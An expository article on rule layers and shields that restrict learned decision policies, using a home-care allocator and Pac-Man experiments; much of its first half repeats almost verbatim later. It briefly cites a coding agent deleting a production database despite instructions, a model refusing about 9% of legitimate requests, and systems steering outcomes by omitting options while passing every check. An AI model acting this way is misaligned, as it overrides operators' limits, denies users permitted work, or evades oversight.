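# Rule layers above learned decision policies: keeping constraints separate from optimisation in deployed AI

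## What is a rule layer above a learned policy?

A rule layer is a component of an automated decision system that uses explicit, readable rules to determine which actions a learned policy may take in a given situation. The policy is trained on data to estimate which action will turn out best, and it chooses among the actions the rules allow.

People build systems this way when a decision depends on both an estimate and what the organisation permits. A policy trained on thousands of earlier visits may estimate well which patient would gain most from a visit this afternoon. But the organisation has to decide whether an assistant without clinical training may deal with an open wound alone, because data about past visits can't settle that.

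Builders of AI applications use the word "policy" in different ways, according to a survey in *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026). Security engineers mean access rules, application developers mean business logic, and reinforcement-learning researchers mean the trained model itself. A rule layer sits above a policy in the researchers' sense and restricts it.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

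In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program improves its choices by acting and observing the results. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual notation. The *state*, S_t, is the set of facts that describe the situation at decision time t, such as a patient's health indicators. The *action*, A_t, is the option the program selects, such as giving or withholding a treatment. The *reward*, R_t, is a number that measures what the program should increase. The *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Many policies are based on an *action value*, Q(s, a), which is the expected total reward if the program takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

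A *Markov decision process* ties these pieces together by assuming that the next state depends only on the present state and action, written p(s′ | s, a). The state therefore has to contain everything relevant. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot that has only its current camera image. Two identical images can correspond to different speeds, so the same action can lead to different results. Rules depend on the state in much the same way, so a rule about open wounds cannot work if nobody has recorded the wound.

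A *contextual bandit* is a one-step decision problem. The action affects the reward but not which case arrives next, so the action value reduces to the expected immediate reward, Q(s, a) = E[R | s, a].

Many contextual bandits are *allocators*, policies that assign a limited resource. In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) built one that assigns tasks to human experts or AI models, each with a fixed share of the workload. The best such allocator gives a task x to the agent a with the highest μ_a(x) − λ_a, where μ_a(x) is that agent's expected accuracy and λ_a is a penalty for using up its capacity. The capacity limits hold on average over many tasks, so any single task may still go to any agent. The rules in a rule layer usually apply to each case separately.

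### An invented example

Suppose a home-care agency uses an allocator to decide how to respond when a patient reports a problem. The example and all its numbers are invented. The allocator has four options, and for one patient with an open wound, it has learned the values and choice probabilities below.

| Option | Learned value | Choice probability | Allowed under the wound rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
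| Phone call | 5 | 0.10 | No |
| Assistant visit | 8 | 0.50 | No |
| Nurse visit | 7 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Hospital referral | 3 | 0.10 | Yes |

On its own, the allocator sends an assistant half the time, perhaps because patients in the training data liked that assistants arrive sooner and stay longer. But the agency requires a clinician to see any open wound, which removes the first two options. The remaining actions, a nurse visit and a hospital referral, are the *allowed set*. The allocator still chooses between them, and this remaining choice is its *residual discretion*.

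The example is a contextual bandit as long as the agency treats each request as a separate case. The agency would need the full Markov decision process to account for how today's visit affects next week's wound, but the rule would be the same in either model.

### The path of one decision

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built a rule layer for a program that plays the arcade game Pac-Man. One module works out the state of the game and lists the possible moves. A separate module, the supervisor, removes the moves that break a rule. The trained policy then picks the highest-valued move from those left, and the supervisor logs events for later study. Other designs have the same elements, but the policy chooses first and the rule layer checks its choice afterwards.

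The path starts with facts about the case, and applying the rules does not correct errors in those facts. In Pac-Man, the player can eat a ghost only after swallowing a "power pellet", which makes the ghosts "scared". Neufeld and colleagues' rule against eating ghosts applied only to scared ones. Sometimes Pac-Man reached the pellet and a ghost in the same move. The ghost was not yet scared when the rule was checked, so the rule did not apply, and Pac-Man ate the ghost. A similar error in home care would be a patient's file that still describes a wound as closed when it opened this morning.

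A person or program has to draw up the list of candidate actions, and the rules can only remove items from it. *Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) argues that much of the real power lies in drawing up this list, because a system can pass every check at the end of the process and still steer the outcome by never proposing certain valid options. If the agency's scheduling software dropped nurse visits from the list on busy days, the wound rule would leave the hospital referral as the only option, and every record would show that the system had followed its rules. The paper is mainly about agents that shape the options offered to a human decision-maker, but the point holds for any rule layer that takes its candidates from elsewhere.

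The rules then produce the allowed set, and the policy chooses from it. For the patient with the wound, the nurse visit has the higher value, 7 against 3. The two forbidden options together had 0.60 of the original probability, and designs differ in how they handle that probability.

A filter is useless if actions can be executed without passing through it. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, sets out the conditions needed to guarantee that no unsafe action of a given kind occurs. The system must check every effect against authoritative information before it happens, and the facts must not be able to change between the check and the action. At least one check must also block each unsafe action of that kind. A coordinator who books assistants by phone breaks the first condition, because the software doesn't check those bookings.

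The last step is to record the facts at the time, the candidates, the version of the rules in force, the allowed set and the final choice. Without all of these, nobody can later tell whether the rules or the allocator kept the assistant at home.

### Why keep the rules apart?

One reason to keep the rules separate is that people can read them. A clinical manager with no training in statistics can tell whether the wound rule is right, which she cannot do with the several thousand numbers inside the allocator.

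Another is ownership. The central principle of Open Policy Agent's *Philosophy*, the design document for a general-purpose rule engine for software, is that the people responsible for the rules should be able to read, write, analyse and version them separately from the service the rules govern. In the agency, the clinical lead would own the wound rule and the data team would tune the allocator. Neither would need the other's permission for routine work, and a data scientist trying to improve the average score could not accidentally loosen the rule.

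The third reason, and the one with some experimental support, is that rules can change without retraining. Neufeld and colleagues added rules above a Pac-Man policy that had learned to hunt scared ghosts, and left the policy itself unchanged. Without the supervisor, it ate on average 0.89 blue ghosts and 0.81 orange ones per game, over 100 games. With a rule against eating blue ghosts but not orange ones, the averages were 0.01 and 0.79. From the supervisor's violation reports, each with a timestamp and the state of the game, they identified four places in the maze where Pac-Man could get trapped with no lawful move. They added a rule to steer it away from those places when a ghost was near, and the blue average fell to 0.00. The average score dropped from 1,413.8 to 1,336.2.

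This is a small demonstration, in a game with five possible moves and a maze the researchers knew completely. A drop from 0.01 to 0.00 is about one fewer ghost per hundred games. Still, the demonstration shows the whole cycle of rule, record, diagnosis and new rule, without a training run.

### The alternative of putting the rule in the reward

A designer could train the policy to follow the rule, instead of adding a separate layer, by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the policy breaks it, but the policy can still break the rule when the forbidden option scores high enough. Suppose the agency takes 2 points off any option without a clinician when the wound is open. After training, the assistant visit's score falls from 8 to 6, and the allocator chooses the nurse visit, which scores 7. For another patient with an open wound, the assistant visit scored 10 before the penalty and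 the nurse visit 7. The assistant visit now scores 8, so the allocator still chooses it. An allocator that chooses by probability may also sometimes send an assistant to the first patient.

A larger penalty helps up to a point, but Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, show with a small example that sometimes no size of penalty gives the right answer. The task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimise cos(x) while keeping sin(x) at or below some limit ε between 0 and 1. The correct solution is x = arcsin(ε), exactly at the limit. If a penalty replaces the limit, the task becomes minimising cos(x) + c·sin(x), where c is the size of the penalty. For any c below 1 the answer is x = π/2, which breaks the limit. For any c above 1 the answer is x = 0, which stays further below the limit than required and gives the worst possible value of the objective. At c = 1 these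 two answers tie, so no value of c gives the correct solution.

Finding a workable penalty also takes time, since each attempt can require a full training run. In one case that Ramirez and colleagues reproduce, it took seven runs to get a neural network with half its connections removed. Their third objection, the most relevant to oversight, is that lowering a penalty weakens a requirement just as surely as relaxing a stated limit does, but the change is less visible because it can pass for routine tuning.

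Their own remedy is to train the model under explicit constraints, which is different from adding a rule layer, and they accept that a penalty may suit a soft preference. The agency's wish to keep travel times short is one such preference. Forbidding every long drive would be silly, and a small deduction per mile is enough.

Neufeld and colleagues point out that when a rule is part of the reward, even a small revision to the rule means retraining the policy from scratch.

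### The alternative of an instruction to the model

If the policy is a language model, an easier option is to write the rule into the model's instructions. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. It doesn't guarantee compliance, because the only thing applying the rule is the model that might break it. She cites a coding agent that deleted a production database despite clear instructions to change nothing.

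Instructions do have a large effect, though. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 requests designed to lead it into forbidden actions in simulated business software. Including the rules in its instructions cut the share of episodes with a violation from over 98% to 14.8% on one set of tests and 13.2% on another. The model also refused about 9% of legitimate requests. This violation rate may be good enough for a preference, but for the wound rule it would mean sending the wrong person in roughly one in seven difficult cases.

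*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports a weaker effect, with violations in risky cases falling from 286 to 122 out of 300 when the instructions included organisational rules. The experiment withheld the facts the model needed to apply those rules, so I would not read this as a measure of how badly models follow rules.

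## What is a rule layer above a learned policy?

A rule layer is a component of an automated decision system that uses explicit, readable rules to determine which actions a learned policy may take in a given situation. The policy is trained on data to estimate which action will turn out best, and it chooses among the actions the rules allow.

People build systems this way when a decision depends on both an estimate and a rule about what is allowed. A policy trained on thousands of earlier visits may estimate well which patient would gain most from a visit this afternoon. But the organisation has to decide whether an assistant without clinical training may deal with an open wound alone, because data about past visits cannot settle that.

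Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, surveyed how builders of AI applications use the word "policy". Security engineers mean access rules, application developers mean limits on what a program may do or output, and reinforcement-learning researchers mean the trained model itself. A rule layer sits above a policy in the researchers' sense, and its rules restrict the trained model.

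### States, actions, rewards and policies

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program improves its choices by acting and observing the results. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) set out the usual notation in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*. The *state*, S_t, is the set of facts describing the situation at decision time t, such as a patient's health indicators. The *action*, A_t, is the option the program selects, such as delivering or withholding a treatment. The *reward*, R_t, is a number that measures what the program should increase. The *policy*, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Many policies are based on an *action value*, Q(s, a), which is the expected total reward if the program takes action a in state s and then follows its policy.

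A *Markov decision process* combines these pieces and assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action, written p(s′ | s, a). For this to hold, the state must contain everything relevant. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has only its current camera image. Two identical images can correspond to different speeds, so the same action can lead to different results. Rules depend on the state in much the same way, so a rule about open wounds can't work if nobody has recorded the wound.

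A *contextual bandit* is a one-step decision problem. The action affects the reward but not which case arrives next, so the action value is the expected immediate reward, Q(s, a) = E[R | s, a].

Some contextual bandits are *allocators*, meaning policies whose actions assign a limited resource. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) describes one that assigns tasks to human experts or AI models, each with a fixed share of the workload. The best allocator gives a task x to the agent a with the highest μ_a(x) − λ_a, where μ_a(x) is that agent's expected accuracy and λ_a is a penalty for using up its capacity. The capacity limit holds on average over many tasks, so any single task may still go to any agent, whereas a rule layer applies its rules to each case.

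### An invented example

Suppose a home-care agency has an allocator that decides how to respond when a patient reports a problem. This example and its numbers are invented. The allocator has four options. For one patient with an open wound, it has learned the values and choice probabilities below.

| Option | Learned value | Choice probability | Allowed under the wound rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone call | 5 | 0.10 | No |
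| Assistant visit | 8 | 0.50 | No |
| Nurse visit | 7 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Hospital referral | 3 | 0.10 | Yes |

On its own, the allocator sends an assistant half the time, perhaps because assistants arrive sooner and stay longer, and patients in the training data did well with that. But the agency requires a clinician to see any open wound, which rules out the first two options. The remaining actions, a nurse visit and a hospital referral, are the *allowed set*. The allocator still chooses between them, and this choice is its *residual discretion*.

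The example is a contextual bandit as long as the agency treats each request as a separate case. To account for how today's visit affects the wound next week, it would need the full Markov decision process. The rule's wording would be the same in either model.

### The path of one decision

In *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built a rule layer for a program that plays Pac-Man. One module works out the state of the game and lists the possible moves. A separate module, the supervisor, removes the moves that break a rule. The trained policy then picks the highest-value move from those left. The supervisor also logs events for later study. In other designs, the policy chooses first and the rule layer checks its choice.

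The process starts with facts about the case, and the rules don't catch errors in those facts. In Pac-Man, the player can eat a ghost only after swallowing a "power pellet", which makes the ghosts "scared". Neufeld and colleagues' rule against eating ghosts applied only when a ghost was scared. Sometimes Pac-Man reached the pellet and a ghost in the same move. The ghost was not yet scared when the rule was checked, so the rule did not apply and Pac-Man ate the ghost. A similar error would occur in home care if a patient's wound opened this morning but the file still listed it as closed.

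A person or program has to draw up the list of candidate actions, and the rules can only remove items from it. *Towards Selection as Power* (de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) argues that in regulated fields much of the risk lies in this step, because a system can pass every check at the end of the process and still steer the outcome by never proposing certain valid options. If the agency's scheduling software dropped nurse visits from the list on busy days, the wound rule would leave the hospital referral as the only option, and every record would show that the system had followed its rules. The paper is mainly about agents that shape the options put before a human, but the point holds for any rule layer that takes its candidates from elsewhere.

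The rules then produce the allowed set, and the learned policy chooses from it. For the patient with the wound, the nurse visit has the higher value, 7 against 3. The two forbidden options originally had a combined probability of 0.60, and designs differ in what they do with it.

Execution matters because a filter is of little use if actions can bypass it. For example, a coordinator who books assistants by phone, outside the software, bypasses the rule. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, sets out the conditions needed to guarantee that no unsafe action of a given kind occurs. The system must check every effect before it happens, against authoritative information, with no gap between check and action in which the facts could change. Each unsafe action of that kind must also fail at least one check.

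The last step is to record the decision. A useful record includes the facts at the time, the candidates, the version of the rules in force, the allowed set and the final choice. Without all of these, nobody can later tell whether the assistant stayed at home because of the rules or because of the allocator.

### Why keep the rules apart?

One reason to keep the rules separate is that people can read them. A clinical manager with no training in statistics can read the wound rule and judge whether it is right, which she cannot do with the thousands of numbers inside an allocator.

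Separate rules can also have separate owners. The central idea of Open Policy Agent's *Philosophy*, the design document of a general-purpose engine for evaluating rules in software, is that the people responsible for the rules should be able to read, write, analyse and version them separately from the service they govern. In the agency, the clinical lead would own the wound rule and the data team would tune the allocator, so a data scientist trying to improve the average score could not loosen the rule by accident.

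Finally, the rules can change without retraining. In a small experiment, Neufeld and colleagues added rules to a Pac-Man policy that had learned to hunt scared ghosts, leaving the policy itself unchanged. Without the supervisor, it ate an average of 0.89 blue ghosts and 0.81 orange ones per game over 100 games. With a rule against eating only blue ghosts, the averages were 0.01 and 0.79. The supervisor's violation reports, each with a timestamp and the state of the game, pointed to four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply. They then added a rule to steer it away from those places when a ghost was near. The blue average fell to 0.00, and the average score dropped from 1,413.8 to 1,336.2.

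The experiment used a game with five possible moves, and a fall from 0.01 to 0.00 is about one ghost in a hundred games. Still, it goes through the whole cycle of rule, record, diagnosis and new rule without a training run.

### Putting the rule in the reward

A designer could skip the separate layer and teach the rule to the policy by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the policy breaks it. Suppose the agency takes 2 points off any option without a clinician when the wound is open. After training, the assistant visit scores 6 instead of 8, so the policy chooses the nurse visit, which scores 7. But for another patient with an open wound, the assistant visit might have scored 10 before the penalty and the nurse visit 7. The assistant visit now scores 8, and the policy still chooses it. The policy will break the rule for any patient whose assistant visit scored over 2 points more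 than the nurse visit before the penalty.

A larger penalty would fix this patient's case, but some problems can't be fixed by a penalty of any size. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a small example. Choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimise cos(x) while keeping sin(x) at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. The correct solution is x = arcsin(ε), exactly at the limit. If we replace the limit with a penalty and minimise cos(x) + c·sin(x), no value of c gives that solution. For any c below 1 the answer is x = π/2, which breaks the limit. For any c above 1 the answer is x = 0, which keeps sin(x) below the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos(x). At c = 1 these two answers tie.

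Finding a workable penalty also takes time, since each attempt can require a full training run. In one case that Ramirez and colleagues reproduce, it took seven runs to produce a neural network with half its connections removed. Their objection about accountability matters more for oversight. Relaxing a stated limit is a visible change, whereas lowering a penalty also weakens the requirement but can pass for routine tuning.

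Their own remedy is to train the model under explicit constraints, which differs from adding a rule layer, and they accept that a penalty may suit a soft preference. The agency's wish to keep travel times short is one such preference. Forbidding every long drive would be silly, and a small deduction per mile is enough. A rule in the reward is also slow to revise because, as Neufeld and colleagues point out, even a small change in its definition means retraining the policy from scratch.

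### Putting the rule in an instruction

If the policy is a language model, an easier option is to write the rule into the model's instructions and ask it to comply. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. It doesn't guarantee compliance, because the only thing applying the rule is the model that might break it. She cites a coding agent that deleted a production database after clear instructions to change nothing.

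Instructions do have a large effect, though. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 requests designed to lead it into forbidden actions in simulated software environments. Adding the rules to its instructions cut the share of episodes in which it took a forbidden action from over 98% to 14.8% on one set of tests and 13.2% on another. The model also refused about 9% of legitimate requests. That may be good enough for a preference, but a similar violation rate for the wound rule would mean sending the wrong person in roughly one difficult case out of seven.

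*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports a weaker effect. Violations in risky cases fell from 286 out of 300 to 122 out of 300 when the instructions included organisational rules. This result is a poor measure of how well models follow rules, because the experiment withheld the facts the model needed to apply them. A rule layer without those facts would also have failed.

Instructions can also cover requirements that a rule layer cannot, such as avoiding flattery or a brusque tone with a frightened patient, because nobody knows how to write an exact test for these. Baracaldo accepts softer methods for requirements this vague but objects to using them for concrete ones.

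### What makes a layer editable and evaluable

A rule layer is *editable* when its rules sit outside the policy's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), people can change them, and each change produces a new version. *Beyond Monolithic Models* (Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola, 2026) compares how three designs of an office assistant would absorb a new approval rule. If training has built the rules into the model, the team retrains it and tests everything again. If the rules are scattered through prompts, the team edits some text but has no agreed way to check the result. If the rules form a separate bundle, the team issues a new version, reruns the tests at the bundle's boundary, and goes back to the old version if something breaks. The comparison is a software design argument based on an illustrative scenario, without measurements.

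Suppose the agency now trains its assistants in wound care, and the clinical lead amends the rule to allow them. The assistant visit returns to the allowed set and, with a value of 8, becomes the allocator's first choice without any change to the policy's weights. Such an edit is easy to make, but it also lets the policy act on whatever preferences it has learned, including those that nobody examined while the rule blocked them.

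A rule is *evaluable* when it gives a definite answer on a recorded case, though that answer can be wrong if the record is out of date. Shang and colleagues use rules such as a $500 limit on each transfer, which a short program checks by comparing the proposed amount with the limit. They could apply a rule only where the software supplied the fields the check needed, and they discarded any test case on which the checker could not reach a definite judgement. The wound rule needs a field for the state of the wound and a list of which actions involve a clinician. It also needs a default for when the field is blank, and the cautious choice would be to treat "unknown" as "open". "Frail patients should get prompt attention" is not evaluable until someone defines "frail" and decides how many hours count as "prompt".

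A rule can have either property without the other. An instruction to a language model is easy to edit, but it can produce different outcomes for the same case on different days. A check written into the scheduling software's code gives the same answer every time, but the clinical lead needs a programmer and a new release to change it. Open Policy Agent is designed to provide both properties, with rules that a machine enforces automatically and that their owners can update at any time without rebuilding the software.

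## How does the layer restrict what the policy can choose?

The rules determine which actions are allowed, but the system also needs a mechanism to restrict the policy to them. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts 47 published methods by what they do with a forbidden action. Masking removes it before the policy chooses. Replacement swaps it for an allowed action after the policy has chosen, and projection changes it to the nearest allowed one. In an allocator, the choice of mechanism affects who gets what.

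### Masking, replacement and projection

All of these mechanisms rely on a function φ(s, a), which equals 1 if the rules allow action a in state s and 0 if they forbid it.

*Masking* sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1 again:

π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) · π(a | s) / Σ_b φ(s, b) · π(b | s)

The denominator is the total probability that the policy originally gave to allowed actions. If the policy gave all its probability to forbidden actions, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, give each allowed action equal probability in that case. A policy that always takes the highest-valued action doesn't need the formula. It takes the allowed action with the highest Q(s, a), as the supervised Pac-Man policy did.

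*Replacement* lets the policy choose first and then checks the choice:

executed action = a if φ(s, a) = 1, and ψ(s) if φ(s, a) = 0

Here the function ψ supplies the substitute action. Krasowski and colleagues found two common kinds. One draws at random from the allowed set, and the other uses a fallback prepared in advance, such as braking. Only the fallback is practical when there is no time to work out the whole allowed set. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software library that also lets the user choose the allowed action with the lowest risk or the highest learned value as the substitute.

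*Projection* solves a small optimisation problem:

ã = the action b that minimises dist(a, b), subject to φ(s, b) = 1

The function dist measures how far apart two actions are. This distance has an obvious meaning for quantities such as minutes, speeds or voltages, so projection suits continuous actions. Discrete options may have no sensible distance between them. At the home-care agency, for example, it is unclear whether a phone call is nearer to a nurse visit or to a hospital referral. Masking suits discrete lists because the software can check each option in turn, with work proportional to the length of the list. Replacement works for both continuous and discrete actions.

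To see the difference for continuous actions, suppose the agency's allocator also sets the length of each visit, from 0 to 60 minutes, and a rule limits visits to some patients to between 20 and 40 minutes. If the allocator proposes 54 minutes, projection gives 40. Replacement might give a standard 30 minutes, or a random length in the allowed range. Masking is harder, because the software can't check infinitely many lengths one by one. Krasowski and colleagues propose squeezing the full range into the allowed one:

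ã = (a − min A) · (max A_φ − min A_φ) / (max A − min A) + min A_φ

A is the full range and A_φ is the allowed range. The proposal of 54 minutes becomes 54 · 20/60 + 20 = 38, and a proposal of 36 minutes, which the rule already allowed, becomes 32. The squeeze would therefore alter even the permitted choices of a policy trained without it, though a policy trained with it can learn to compensate. The method requires the two ranges to have the same centre, as they do here.

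Projection leaves allowed choices unchanged and moves all others to the edge of the allowed set. If the allocator's proposals were spread evenly from 0 to 60 minutes, a third of all visits would last exactly 20 minutes and another third exactly 40. In tests on a simulated pendulum and a simulated drone, Krasowski and colleagues found that an action at the edge of the allowed set often left very few allowed actions at the next step, and that small numerical errors could leave the optimisation problem without a solution. They advise against projection unless a team already has the equations that the method needs.

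### One rule, several allocations

For the patient with the open wound, the wound rule allows only a nurse visit, which has a probability of 0.30, and a hospital referral, which has a probability of 0.10. The mechanism has to handle the remaining 0.60, which was assigned to options the rule excludes.

Masking divides the remaining probabilities, 0.30 and 0.10, by their sum, 0.40, which gives 0.75 and 0.25. Replacing every blocked choice with a nurse visit adds the blocked 0.60 to the nurse visit's probability. Replacing it with a random allowed option adds 0.30 to the probability of each allowed option.

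| Mechanism | Nurse visit | Hospital referral | Referrals per 1,000 such patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.75 | 0.25 | 250 |
| Replacement with a nurse visit | 0.90 | 0.10 | 100 |
| Replacement with a random allowed option | 0.60 | 0.40 | 400 |

All three allocations obey the wound rule in every case, so an audit that only counted violations would not distinguish them, but one sends four times as many patients to hospital as another. If the agency had picked hospital referral as the fixed substitute, the number sent to hospital would be 700.

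Masking stays closest to what the allocator learned, because it keeps nurse visits three times as likely as referrals. It has the same effect as having the allocator choose again until it picks an allowed option. A fixed substitute depends on the judgement of whoever picked it. A random substitute involves no judgement about the patient and discards the higher value the allocator learned for the nurse visit.

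The contrast is sharper for an allocator that always takes the highest-valued option, which for this patient is the assistant visit. The patient then always gets a nurse with masking, but goes to hospital half the time with random replacement.

The rule's text therefore doesn't determine the outcome. It would make sense for the clinical lead, who owns the wound rule, to choose the substitute too, and for the agency to record that choice with each version of the rules. Otherwise a programmer may make the choice by accepting a default.

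### Why checking one action at a time is not enough

The wound rule concerns one patient and one action, so the layer can apply it with the facts at hand. Other requirements depend on what happens later. Suppose the agency must give a nurse visit to every urgent case. It has n nurse visits left today, and after the present request there will be k more rounds, each of which may bring one urgent case. An ordinary patient now asks for a visit. The agency can safely give one only if

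n − 1 ≥ k

With two visits left and two rounds to come, the condition fails, because giving one visit away would leave only one for the two rounds. If both rounds then brought an urgent case, the agency would have no nurse to send to the second.

A check on the present action alone would miss this, because the agency has visits in stock, no urgent patient is waiting, and giving a visit to an ordinary patient breaks no rule. The violation comes two rounds later, when it is too late to prevent, so the layer has to refuse now. If the next round is ordinary, two visits will be left with only one round to come, and the layer can release a visit then.

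Rules written after an incident can easily miss the mistake that caused it for the same reason. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes a chain of states in which every available action leads one step closer to disaster. Forbidding the last action would be useless, because the mistake was to enter the chain. The agency's incident report would describe the round in which an urgent patient got no nurse, but the agency made its mistake two rounds earlier.

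Looking ahead can also interact with other rules in ways nobody planned. If the ordinary patient has an open wound, the wound rule and the stock condition together leave hospital referral as the only option, even though the case isn't urgent.

### How to construct a shield

A person can work out the stock condition by hand, but most requirements are too complicated for that. A *shield* is a filter that a computer derives from a formal requirement and a model of the environment. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) sets out a construction that later work builds on.

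The requirement has to be a statement that something bad never happens, so that any violation shows up at a definite moment. "Every urgent case gets a nurse in the same round" qualifies, but "Every patient eventually gets a follow-up call" does not, because the call might still come no matter how long the patient has waited. A 30-day deadline would fix that. Engineers write such requirements in *temporal logic*, a notation with symbols for time, such as G for "always" and X for "at the next step".

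The model can be much simpler than the real environment. It has to include every possible next event that affects the safety requirement, but it can leave out everything else, including how likely each event is. For the stock of nurse visits, the model needs the number of visits left, the number of rounds to come and whether the current case is urgent. It can leave out the patients' medical histories, although the allocator uses them.

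Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A controller opens and closes the inflow valve. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while the valve is open. The tank must never run dry or overflow, which is written in temporal logic as G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100). To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

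Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow. In the worst case, 6 litres flow in and nothing flows out. A level of 93 litres would then rise to 99, which is acceptable, but a level of 94 would reach 100 and break the requirement, so the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Closing the valve commits the controller to three seconds without inflow. Up to 3 litres could flow out in that time, so the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres.

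The numbers 93 and 4 follow from the capacity, the flow rates and the three-second rule, and are not written in the requirement itself. A filter that only checked whether the tank was full would let the controller open the valve at 97 litres, and the tank could overflow before the controller was allowed to close it.

Within these limits, the policy is trained to save energy. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in a way the designers don't know, so the policy has to learn this relationship from experience. The shield's model does not include energy use.

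To find the limits automatically, the method combines the requirement and the model into a *safety game* between two players. The environment picks what happens next from the possibilities in the model, and the system picks the action. The system wins if it never breaks the requirement. The *winning region* is the set of states from which the system can win whatever the environment does. The game for the tank has 602 states.

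*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes how to compute this region by working backwards. The algorithm starts with a list of the states that break the requirement. It then repeatedly adds every state from which the environment can force a move into a listed state, whatever the system does, until there are no more to add. The states not on the list form the winning region. The running time grows in proportion to the size of the game.

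In the stock example, the reasoning starts from an urgent case with no visits left. Finishing a round with 0 visits is therefore dangerous if another round is to come. Finishing with 1 visit is dangerous if two rounds are to come, because an urgent case in the first would leave 0 visits for the second. Repeating this step marks every combination with fewer visits than remaining rounds as dangerous. Giving a visit away now reduces n to n − 1, so the condition is n − 1 ≥ k.

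The finished shield allows an action only if every outcome in the model stays inside the winning region. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield is also as permissive as possible, meaning it forbids an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then lead to a violation whatever the policy did afterwards.

A shield can sit before or after the policy. A shield placed before the policy acts as a mask, giving it a list of allowed actions. Könighofer and colleagues note that this is easy for algorithms that have a version designed to accept a mask, but can be difficult for others. A shield placed after the policy replaces unsafe actions, and can protect a finished policy that has no provision for masks. The policy can also rank its actions, and the shield then takes the first safe one.

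In the basic version of the later placement, the designers pick an arbitrary safe action in advance as the substitute. That may be harmless for a valve with two positions, but for the patient with the wound it could mean a 10% or a 70% chance of going to hospital.

Games of this kind need a finite list of states, which is awkward for continuous systems such as drones and robot arms. Krasowski and colleagues describe two common ways to look ahead in these systems, both of which use projection. A *control barrier function* limits how fast the system may approach the edge of the safe region. *Model predictive control* searches for a short sequence of actions that ends somewhere the system can stay safe indefinitely. If it finds none, the system continues with the sequence from the previous step.

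### Shields that accept some risk

A shield built this way treats a remote possibility just like a likely one. In the stock example, it blocks a visit to the ordinary patient even if urgent cases are rare. Suppose each of the two later rounds independently has a 10% chance of bringing an urgent case. Giving away one of the two visits then causes a failure only if both rounds bring urgent cases, a 1% chance. Many agencies would accept that risk to help a patient today.

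Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed shields that use such probabilities. Pranger and Könighofer define the risk of an action as

risk(s, a) = Σ_s′ p(s′ | s, a) · V_min(s′)

where V_min(s′) is the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy could achieve from state s′. The shield allows the action if its risk is at or below a threshold.

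The weak point is V_min, which gives the risk assuming the policy behaves as safely as possible from the next step on, although nothing forces it to. Könighofer and colleagues show the problem with a four-step task. At each step, action A is safe and action B has a 10% chance of ending in a bad state. The total risk must not exceed 10%. At every step, taking B once and A from then on would meet the limit, so the shield allows B every time. A policy that always takes B ends in a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

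Könighofer and colleagues accept this drawback because methods that count past risks tend to be cautious and hard to compute, and those methods restrict the policy even when the past risks caused no harm. Whether the drawback is acceptable depends on what the threshold is meant to measure. A manager might read "10%" as the chance that something goes wrong in a day, but the shield doesn't guarantee that limit.

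Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, enforce the limit on total risk by adding a risk budget to the state. Before each action, the policy must assign a budget to every possible next state. The probability-weighted average of these budgets must not exceed the current budget, and no state may get a budget below its V_min. A bad state has a V_min of 1, so its budget is always 1.

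In the four-step task, the policy starts with a budget of 0.1. If it takes B, the new budget q for the case where nothing goes wrong must satisfy 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · q ≤ 0.1. The only solution is q = 0, after which the policy can only take A. It can therefore take B with probability 1 only once, and the total risk stays at 10%. The method requires the designers to know the probabilities that matter for safety.

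Heck and colleagues prove that without such a budget, no shield for probabilistic requirements can guarantee safety without interfering with any safe policy. In their example, one of two situations occurs with equal probability, and each offers a safe action and an action that leads to the bad state. The total risk must not exceed 50%. A policy that takes the bad action in only one situation meets this limit, but a policy that takes it in both always reaches the bad state. The shield only has a record of the situation that occurred, so when the policy takes the bad action there, the shield cannot determine what the policy would have done in the other situation. It therefore either blocks some policies that meet the limit or allows one that doesn't.

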